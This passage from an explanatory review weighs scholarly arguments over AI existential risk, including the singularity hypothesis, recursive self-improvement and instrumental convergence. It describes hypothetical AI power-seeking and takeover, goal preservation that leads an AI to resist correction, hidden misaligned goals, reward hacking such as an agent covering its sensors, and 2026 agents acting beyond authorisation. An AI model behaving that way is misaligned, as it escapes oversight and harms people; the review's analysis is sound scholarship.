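Moore's law is again the weak point. Bostrom imagines that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that progress was getting easier, and says this roughly matches the historical record. But the chip industry's effort was far from constant, and Thorstad denies that doubling the hardware doubles the intelligence. When he corrects both points, the record suggests that progress was getting harder. This is probably the most successful part of the article because it removes the historical support for the assumption that produces the explosion, though it doesn't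 show that AI research will follow the same course as chip research.

### What follows about catastrophe if Thorstad is right

In the best-known argument for existential risk from AI, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky use the singularity hypothesis to explain how one system could quickly gain power over everyone else. If Thorstad is right, that argument is much weaker. He welcomes attempts to argue for the risk without the hypothesis, but he thinks anyone who does so must also show that a slowly improving AI could still get ahead of its rivals and of human countermeasures, that a less powerful AI could still destroy humanity, and that a more distant danger needs attention now.

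These are fair demands, but they do not show that the risk is small. In the earlier illustration, catastrophe needs four conditions, each with a probability of 50%. Slower progress would make AI less likely to become powerful enough, and people less likely to fail to stop it in time. Cutting both probabilities to 25% would lower the probability of catastrophe from 6.25% to about 1.6%. Calling that risk negligible would still require arguments about what goals the systems would have and what people would do.

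To show how much anyone forecasting destruction has to prove, Thorstad argues that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Even if he is right, such a war could kill a large part of humanity, and an AI disaster could likewise cause mass death without meeting his standard for existential risk.

Catastrophe may also be possible without an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that lists criticisms of the intelligence explosion, mentions several writers who say that readers wrongly treat the case for catastrophe as a single chain of events. These writers prefer a diagram with many separate paths, like those engineers draw to find the ways a power plant could fail. Thorstad's argument rules out the paths that need very rapid growth,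 or makes them less likely.

He says the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". But his arguments support the more cautious conclusion he reaches elsewhere, that substantial confidence in the hypothesis would be inappropriate at this time.

### The reply: a weaker hypothesis may be worrying enough

The most direct reply is *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which is roughly what Thorstad attacks, from a weak one. The weak version predicts a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, but makes much more modest claims about how far and fast the growth would go. Davidson and his co-author argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments behind it, and faces less serious objections.

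The claim about safety is plausible because safeguards depend on time. If developers normally need six months to find the dangerous faults in a new system, but faster AI research produces a much more capable system every two months, they will fall three generations behind, even if no system is a thousand times more intelligent than people. The argument can fail, however, because developers need not fall behind if AI speeds up safety testing as much as everything else, or if they wait for the tests before going on.

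*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an abstract on the same dispute, takes a similar position. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but calls rapid changes that matter for safety credible. On this view, Thorstad is right about the strong version of the hypothesis, but this weakens the case for worrying about AI less than one might expect.

Davidson and his co-author also support their case for strong growth with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate. In the model's default setting, doubling the effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A reader of the draft objected that copies of one system are not like new colleagues, because they share training and blind spots. The co-author replied that copies of one outstanding engineer could work on different problems, while a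 company that kept hiring from a limited pool would have to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed that the first few copies would help, but expected a firm staffed entirely by them to suffer from groupthink. Nobody has enough experience with automated research teams to say who is right.

The same reader found two errors in the numbers. The draft gave the lower end of one range as 0.082 when the source had 0.82, and it took another figure from the wrong column of a table. The co-author accepted both corrections. The authors had posted the draft for comment and aimed to publish it in a journal. It counts as a preprint unless a journal version turns up, but critics could still check the working and get a reply.

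### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Thorstad and his critics disagree about how much improvements in AI speed up AI research, and economists have begun to estimate this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if companies stopped adding people and computing power.

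Their basic model has two feedback loops. Existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps to make further discoveries. Economists measure the strength of each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates if

a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the effect of existing discoveries on the pace of new ones, b is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and c is the effect of discoveries on AI capability. Thorstad's point about ideas becoming harder to find amounts to saying that a is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues agree that it is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. If a is 0.6, for example, acceleration requires b × c to exceed 0.4.

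They apply this to real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They estimate that AI research would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

The best available figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the effect. A survey of technical workers put the gains at 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point over the same range.

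The 15% threshold is uncertain. It is based on the assumptions that algorithms become three times as efficient each year (the same result takes a third of the computing power) and that research inputs also triple. The paper lists other estimates of the efficiency gain. Putting them into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives the following thresholds.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain per index point needed for acceleration |
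|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models only) | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. But that estimate may be wrong, and research inputs may have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, the finding that 9% is less than 15% deserves little weight.

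Two of the paper's authors make the same point in a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The note carries a warning that it has had less review than METR's research posts. The paper is a preprint, so neither has the standing of Thorstad's article. However, both use evidence that did not exist when he wrote.

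Sceptics and worried observers may not be able to judge the strength of AI's self-improvement loop from the pace of progress either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another preprint, borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics. Above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. According to its model, AI research could pass that point before progress visibly speeds up, and progress could also be rapid even if AI research hasn't passed it.

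### Which of Thorstad's premises have held up

The evidence still supports his premise that ideas become harder to find. Studies of software and AI algorithms, like those of older industries, find that discoveries alone do not produce acceleration. But AI now contributes noticeably to the research, so the second loop is no longer hypothetical. Cunningham and colleagues report a test that compared AI's decisions about how to proceed with AI research to those of human researchers. The AI's decisions were better in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released the year before. Anthropic ran this test on its own model and has an interest in the result.

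His premise about bottlenecks remains plausible. In 2024 OpenAI seems to have used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If automated researchers need as many experiments as human ones, a shortage of chips could hold them back however capable they are. Two economists tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

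AI may also speed up only the parts of research where answers are easy to check. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps, each taking half the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power for one of them to almost nothing. The process becomes about twice as efficient, then stops improving until someone speeds up the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They also think AI might become superhuman at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. If they are right, AI could produce dramatic results in mathematics and programming while fields where answers are harder to check change slowly.

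The argument from physical limits has weakened, at least for the near future. Moore's law may be ending, but AI companies have bought more chips instead of waiting for better ones. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Limits on electricity, money and public patience may replace limits on transistor size. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

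The evidence on how intelligence grows with computing power depends on the measure. Scores on the Epoch index rise by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. But he also said that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and researchers have since proposed one. They measure tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and find the length at which an AI succeeds on half of its attempts. Thomas Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks involve software, and a system that can do a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

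The scale used to measure intelligence makes no difference to whether AI research can speed itself up. On a stretched scale, each discovery seems to add more intelligence, but each unit of intelligence adds less to research, and the two changes cancel out. Thorstad's doubts about "33 million times more intelligent" are therefore less relevant to this question, though they are still a good objection to vague claims about godlike machines.

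If Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is right, AI research is not currently accelerating on its own. AI can still improve quickly, because companies keep adding researchers and computing power. The estimate does not cover how a capable system would behave. Cunningham and colleagues mention catastrophe only indirectly, when they say that a sudden rise in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

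### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In a 2024 paper in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the much stronger claim to have proved that creating human-like AI by machine learning is computationally intractable. The time needed to solve an intractable problem grows explosively as the problem gets larger. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years.

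The proof starts from an idealised learning task in which an engineer has a supply of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. A learning method has to use these examples to produce a program, no longer than some set length, that chooses suitable behaviour in new situations. The program only has to do slightly better than random choice, which would succeed 5% of the time if 5 out of 100 possible behaviours suited a situation. The method is allowed to fail on most attempts.

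Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for this task could also be used to solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Solving it means determining, roughly, whether some short program predicts a set of data perfectly or no such program does noticeably better than guessing. The engineer would give the data to the learning method and check whether the resulting program beat chance. Earlier work had found Perfect-vs-Chance intractable, so a fast method for the learning task can't exist either. The result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, depends on assumptions about hard problems that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

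Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), objects to the proof's assumptions about the data. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the learning method must handle any pattern in the data, including patterns that human behaviour would never produce. Human behaviour has many regularities and may be much easier to learn than the worst case. Similarly, planning the shortest route through a large number of towns is intractable in general, yet delivery companies find good routes every day.

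To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour contains the hard cases, and consider that real learning systems favour some patterns over others, which helps them if the world tends to contain those patterns. Guerzhoy's criticism is a preprint and the proof is in a journal, but the publication record is a poor guide here. A reader with some training can follow both arguments and see that the step from "any data" to "human data" needs a justification.

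The theorem's low standard is another reason for doubt. If the theorem applied directly to ordinary conversation, no practical learning method should produce a program that chooses suitable replies even slightly more often than chance, yet existing chatbots do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success in the situations tested so far doesn't refute it. But then the theorem also doesn't establish at what point machine learning would stop working.

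If the proof does apply to human behaviour, engineers cannot count on machine learning alone to produce a system that behaves like a person in all kinds of situations. That would rule out one way of building one kind of AGI. Engineers might still combine learning with other methods, or build very capable systems that are not human-like. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without playing the way people do. A system could find weaknesses in computer networks, or design a virus, in ways that no person would think of, which might make it harder to predict and control.

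## Reviewed arguments that capable AI would not overpower people

How dangerous a very capable AI would be depends partly on its goals. The usual argument for expecting danger combines two ideas that Nick Bostrom put into their standard form in 2012. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known example, a very intelligent AI wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists these as survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

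Survival is the easiest of these to explain. Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Nobody has to give the robot a fear of death, because staying switched on is part of getting the coffee. Power covers most of the list, since resources, knowledge and survival all increase what an agent can do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out how the two claims lead to a prediction of catastrophe. In outline:

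1. Power is useful for most final goals, so capable agents tend to seek it.
2. Intelligence does not by itself bring good goals or a dislike of power, and developers can't easily be sure before release that training has removed the tendency.
3. A superhuman agent that seeks power would endanger humanity. It might leave people powerless, use its power for goals that harm them, or get rid of them as possible rivals.

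The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a brilliant AI with terrible goals is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who defend this claim and then reason as if they had shown that such an AI is likely. A company that trains an AI to sort mail is more likely to get one that tries to sort mail than one that tries to make paperclips. The prediction that capable AI would overpower people therefore depends heavily on instrumental convergence and on how reliable training is.

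### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the standard argument has a logical flaw. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it with two premises:

- Control premise: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
- Goals premise: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
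- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the control premise, it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, and that breadth is why it would be hard to control. In the goals premise, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, just as "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" do not show that rivers lend money.

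Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, the premise about goals looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, and a machine that surpassed people in every kind of thinking should be able to reconsider its goals too.

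Müller and Cannon argue that if both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the control premise is hard to defend. Programs already play Go far better than people, but they aren't dangerous because they consider only the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a system capable of such thoughts would never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

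The paper considers two ways to rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. The second is that the machine would see what is right but not be moved by it. The paper replies that people who warn of existential risk have not defended the first claim, and that the second would need a substantial argument of its own.

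*Ratio*, a philosophy journal, received the paper in January 2021 and accepted it that June after revisions. The acknowledgements also thank reviewers for another journal, *Analysis*. Cannon then posted *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, and asked readers to find mistakes that he and Müller had missed.

### Whether understanding morality would change a machine's goals

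Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had commented on a draft, replied within months in a preprint, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and leaves open how often it would, but he expects it would hardly ever change that goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead needs some standard for comparing the two goals. Its standard is still the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer of them.

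He also answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs as well as reaching true ones. If "better" simply means "more games of Go won" to the machine, then the claim that it is better to keep a promise, other things being equal, is false by the machine's standard, and a smarter machine would be less likely to accept it.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in *Analysis*, makes a similar case. He says the orthogonality thesis concerns goals and is compatible with a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to do what they recommend.

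Häggström accepts that the machine might stop making paperclips if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them must act on them. He calls this combination a "tall order", since philosophers dispute every part of it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement brings motivation. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks people who hold one are less likely to hold the other, so the true share is probably lower.

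He also thinks that a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation would not protect anyone. Philosophers who believe in such a link already have to explain how some people can talk fluently about right and wrong without caring about it. They usually say these people aren't making genuine moral judgements, and they could say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone.

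These replies refute the claim that a superintelligence would have to be good, but they don't show that it would keep a bad goal. Häggström assumes that the machine has one fixed final goal, and he admits that this makes part of his case circular. People have many goals and often revise one because it conflicts with another. Dung suggests that people never revise basic drives such as eating, though hunger strikers at least overrule theirs. Nobody yet knows whether very capable AI would have a single dominant goal or a mixture like a person's.

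Müller and Cannon's point can still lower an estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence would reason its way to harmless goals should cut the probability of this kind of catastrophe by 30%, but dismissing the risk would require a much larger cut.

### What a machine with random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the orthogonality thesis for the sake of argument but questions whether different goals lead to the same means. Gallow first separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that power would be useful for most goals, and that an agent with those goals would pursue it. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. An AI could likewise have many uses for power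 without finding it worth pursuing.

To find out what an AI would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out, W, gets a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies Sia. The expected utility of an option A is then

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P(W if Sia chooses A)

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. Sia picks the option with the highest total. A random draw means that every D(W) has the same average, is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and gives no information about the others.

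Gallow proves that, in a single choice between any two options, such as seizing a power station and knitting a scarf, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. The two totals have the same average, so the difference between them is as likely to be positive as negative.

Some tendencies do appear when there are more than two options or a series of choices. Sia will more often choose options with predictable results. An option with many possible outcomes mixes good ones with bad ones, so its expected value tends to stay near the average. If the desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the spread of an option's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This gives 1 for a certain outcome and ½ for four equally likely ones. The certain option is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. Gallow doubts that this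 favours power-seeking, because the results of acquiring new technology are hard to predict.

Sia also tends to keep its options open. Suppose it can take prize *a* today or wait for *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* on the following days. Taking a prize ends the game, and Sia has to take *e* if it gets that far. If its desires are random, each prize has a one in five chance of being the one it wants most, so there is a 20% chance that it takes *a* and an 80% chance that it waits.

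This need not even be a preference for survival, although it looks like a preference for power. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing roulette can lead to more choices, so random desires favour pulling the trigger despite a one in six chance of death.

The last tendency is the one closest to Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and choose later between *a* and *b*, or change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. There are three possible results: *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three. An AI that behaved like this might resist attempts to correct its goals.

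Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to anything it wants. This may be right about what rationality means, but it is less useful for predicting what an agent will do. An agent that wants paperclips can foresee that if it stopped wanting them, fewer would be made.

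Gallow concludes that the three tendencies "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. For example, someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He wrote the paper on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, an organisation that warns of extinction risk, and posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, to get criticism before publication.

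### How far the result reaches

Gallow grants the assumption that AI systems have random desires because people who appeal to the orthogonality thesis often reason that way. Companies do not give AI systems random desires, as he knows, so his result is little evidence about trained systems in either direction. Businesses want AI for large projects that need money, computers and other people's cooperation, so the goals they train for may make resources far more useful than a random goal would. But training may also give systems strong objections to taking what isn't theirs.

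A low chance that any one AI system would try to seize power may also not mean that the overall risk is low. If each of 1,000 independent systems had a 0.1% chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63%. Most attempts might fail, and copies of one system are far from independent, but an estimate of the overall risk has to account for the number of systems.

Tarsney replies more formally and partly restores the case for convergence. If one option lets an agent bring about any outcome and another lets it bring about only some of them, the second can't be better for the agent, whatever it wants. But less extreme options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, one option might let it choose between outcomes A and B, and another between C and D. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence may often predict little,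 but that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. He says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe.

Tarsney's result and Gallow's differ partly because they define outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, the agent has no preference between routes that lead to the same outcome. Gallow's agent, Sia, can also care about the route. An agent that hated the idea of taking over would refuse to do it, even if it could then have everything else it wanted. Whether real systems would try to take over therefore depends largely on whether training makes them care how they get their results.

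Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that many agents care how they get what they want. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He argues that predicting catastrophe requires showing that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. In his view, neither the informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical theorems on power-seeking establish this. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes an earlier step. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that the existing accounts do not support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

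Thorstad describes a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o as evidence that language models understand competing values. He told the model to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Dung's distinction between moral understanding and motivation is a problem for this evidence, because the answer shows that the model can recognise the right thing to say, but not how it would act if it had a laboratory and were rewarded for speed.

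Thorstad also points out that many examples given as evidence of extreme misbehaviour come from very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of misalignment a catastrophe would require. In one example, an agent received a reward when it could see no dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Thorstad's paper is a preprint, unlike his 2024 article on the singularity hypothesis.

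### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, goes further than any of these philosophers. In December 2025, the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published his *Artificial General Intelligence*, whose subtitle calls AGI an "illusion". His own institute, the Internet Governance Project, summarized an earlier version in *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), which says that predictions of doom rest on three connected fallacies.

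Mueller considers the belief that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's fundamentally flawed. But dangerous AI might not need to be general. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025), an article in *AI and Ethics*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be the wrong concept for identifying the systems that threaten humanity. Dung notes that an AI might overpower people if it surpassed them in a few strategically important areas. Even if Mueller is right about AGI, that would not show that the risk is small.

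He also accuses people who fear AI of anthropomorphism, or attributing human-like goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation to machines. LeCun made much the same complaint in Paris in 2023. The complaint is fair against anyone who assumes that a clever machine would be ambitious or resentful. But the robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stay switched on without any such feelings, because it must be on to do its task. Gallow offers a more effective criticism by assuming nothing human about the agent and still finding only weak tendencies. Optimists can also anthropomorphize, for instance by expecting a machine to find paperclips pointless because a person would.

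The fallacy of omnipotence is the assumption that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. Mueller's argument is stronger here, because planning alone does not build factories or command armies. If he is right that nearly absolute power is out of reach, the argument from instrumental convergence is also weaker in the cases where Tarsney thinks it predicts most. However, a system could cause a catastrophe without unlimited power, and people might give it much of the power it needed. To support a dismissal, Mueller would have to show that a machine could not realistically get enough power to cause mass death or a lasting loss of control.

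Mueller also claims that people notice misalignment and correct it. Many known cases fit this claim. Dung mentions AI systems that circle endlessly in video games because this earns points, which anyone watching can see. But faults that nobody notices are never recorded, so a list of corrected faults can't show what share of all faults people catch. Even Thorstad, who doubts the case for catastrophe, agrees that bad goals may be hard to detect, since advanced systems are difficult to interpret and one that aimed to disempower people would have good reason to hide it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorisation before anyone stopped them. To judge whether correction will keep working, a reviewer would want to know how long people take to notice a fault and how much damage a system could do in that time.

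### What a policy journal can check

Mueller's three fallacies are about how other people reason about AI, so his evidence is mostly their arguments and what is known about machines and institutions. None of the three depends on a new experiment or measurement. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether he describes his opponents accurately and answers their best arguments.

Reviewers at a policy journal should be able to check the article's claims about the history of regulation, ask how governments have controlled earlier technologies, and decide whether its recommendations follow from its analysis. They are less likely to know whether training can produce stable hidden goals, or whether instrumental convergence depends on human-like desires. The editor could have invited a machine learning researcher or a decision theorist to review it, but readers can't easily find out whether that happened.

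Georgia Tech's announcement quotes Mueller as saying that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". He has a point, but people who study institutions are also often poor judges of what a new kind of machine can do. His conclusion requires both kinds of knowledge, so passing review in one field leaves about half of it without a proper check.

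### How much each paper concludes

| Paper | What it disputes | What it concludes about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon | The logic of the standard argument | That argument fails, but misuse or bad design could still do great damage |
| Gallow | That most goals lead to power-seeking | Instrumental convergence gives weak support for expecting catastrophe |
| Southan, Ward and Semler | That rational agents must preserve their goals | One part of instrumental convergence is mistaken |
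| Thorstad | That AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree | The leading arguments do not establish this |
| Mueller | That AGI makes sense and could dominate people | Fear of an existential threat is misplaced, and particular uses of AI are the real danger |

Only Mueller comes close to saying there is no existential risk. Müller and Cannon end by warning that they could be wrong somewhere, and they say the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake. Gallow says the true parts of instrumental convergence may give reason to worry, and he calls for empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want.

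The papers give conflicting reasons for thinking the risk is low, so they cannot be combined into a single case. Müller and Cannon accept that superhuman general intelligence is a realistic prospect and suggest that it could reflect on its goals and reject bad ones. Mueller thinks the idea of general intelligence in machines is flawed, so he cannot rely on such intelligence to make them behave well.

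None of the papers estimates the probability of catastrophe, but a reader can use them to adjust an estimate. The earlier illustration gave a probability of 6.25%. Someone who had relied on instrumental convergence might read Gallow and lower the probability of dangerous goals from 50% to 10%, which would reduce the total to 1.25%. Gallow's claims are not strong enough to make the total negligible.

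## Comparing a reviewed result with the public claim built on it

Reviewers assess the claims in a manuscript, but they don't usually see the press release, which a university writes later. A public statement can therefore cite a reviewed paper and still make a claim that no reviewer has checked. Georgia Tech publicised Mueller's article as showing that AI poses no existential threat, and Mueller does argue for that in the article. Other papers used to support that claim are about something much narrower.

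In August 2024 the University of Bath (2024) announced that ChatGPT and other large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". Unlike interview remarks with no supporting paper, this claim came with an experimental study, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024). The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published it in the proceedings of its annual meeting, a leading conference for research on computers and human language.

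### What Lu and colleagues tested

Under the most widely used definition, an emergent ability is one that small language models lack, larger ones have, and nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. An earlier team had listed 137 such abilities. Emergent abilities matter for safety because a larger model might acquire a dangerous one just as suddenly.

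In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. For instance, a prompt might contain three film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and a fourth with no label. The model supplies the missing label without being retrained.

Lu and colleagues suspected that many supposedly emergent abilities were really in-context learning. If a test includes examples in the prompt, a high score may only show that the model learned the task from those examples. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments to separate the two explanations. According to heise online's *Study*, they used 20 models and 22 tasks in two settings. The models came from four families: GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA.

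The most important control was to leave out the examples. Without them, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can memorise. The other tested grammar with made-up words, which depends more on command of language than on reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge together explain the apparent emergent abilities.

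Chatbots go through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable answers. Afterwards they can do many tasks without examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues propose that tuned models still rely on in-context learning, with the instruction replacing the examples. Researchers can't test this simply by removing examples from the prompt, because there are none.

Three of the five authors later tested the idea indirectly in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families and compared them with the untuned originals, which received examples in the prompt. They also trained some models to write their own examples and gave those examples to the originals. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks as the originals, so the authors suggest that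 the initial training data limits both.

This fits the theory, but some tasks may be harder for any language model, which would produce a similar correlation. The correlation also doesn't show where the limit lies. Bigoulaeva and colleagues stress that, in their view, models extrapolate from what they have read and don't only recall it. For safety, the important question is how far that extrapolation can go, and the authors say that researchers still don't know exactly how in-context learning works.

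### From "no emergent reasoning" to "no existential threat"

Lu and colleagues did discuss safety in their paper. DailyAI's *Study challenges the narrative of AI posing an 'existential threat'* (2024) quotes them as saying that the ability to follow instructions "does not imply the possibility of latent, potentially-dangerous abilities". The statement is careful because it removes one reason for expecting hidden dangers without claiming there are none.

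DailyAI also quotes a bolder passage, in which Lu and colleagues say their findings hold for any model that hallucinates (confidently states falsehoods) or needs carefully worded prompts, "regardless of scale", and give GPT-4 as an example. But people also state falsehoods with confidence, and they can still reason and plan. A larger model might hallucinate like the ones tested and yet have abilities they lacked. Lu and colleagues are more modest in the abstract, where they call their work "a foundational step" and conclude that the capabilities of language models "should not be overestimated".

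The University of Bath went much further, saying that language models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and that developers can continue to deploy them "without safety concerns", though people could still misuse them. It also described the paper's "over 1000 experiments" as "thousands".

TU Darmstadt, the other university involved, was more cautious, writing in *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024) that there was "no evidence" that language models were developing general intelligent behaviour. Bath said that the tests "clearly demonstrated the absence" of emergent complex reasoning. A reviewer could accept Darmstadt's statement and reject Bath's, because failing to find an ability in 20 models doesn't show that language models lack it.

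Both announcements quote Iryna Gurevych, who led the research with Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath. She said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", then recommended research on "other risks", such as fake news. She may have meant only that AI is dangerous in ways that fall short of extinction, in which case her remark doesn't contradict Bath's headline. She also said that people can control language models' learning "very well after all", which is almost as confident as Bath's wording.

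*Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi's post on the university's policy blog, sets out the missing steps. He argues that a system that works from examples needs explicit and clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks. He concludes that such a system lacks autonomy and poses no existential threat, so policymakers should concentrate on present dangers such as fake news. The blog carries a notice that posts give their authors' views, not the university's position.

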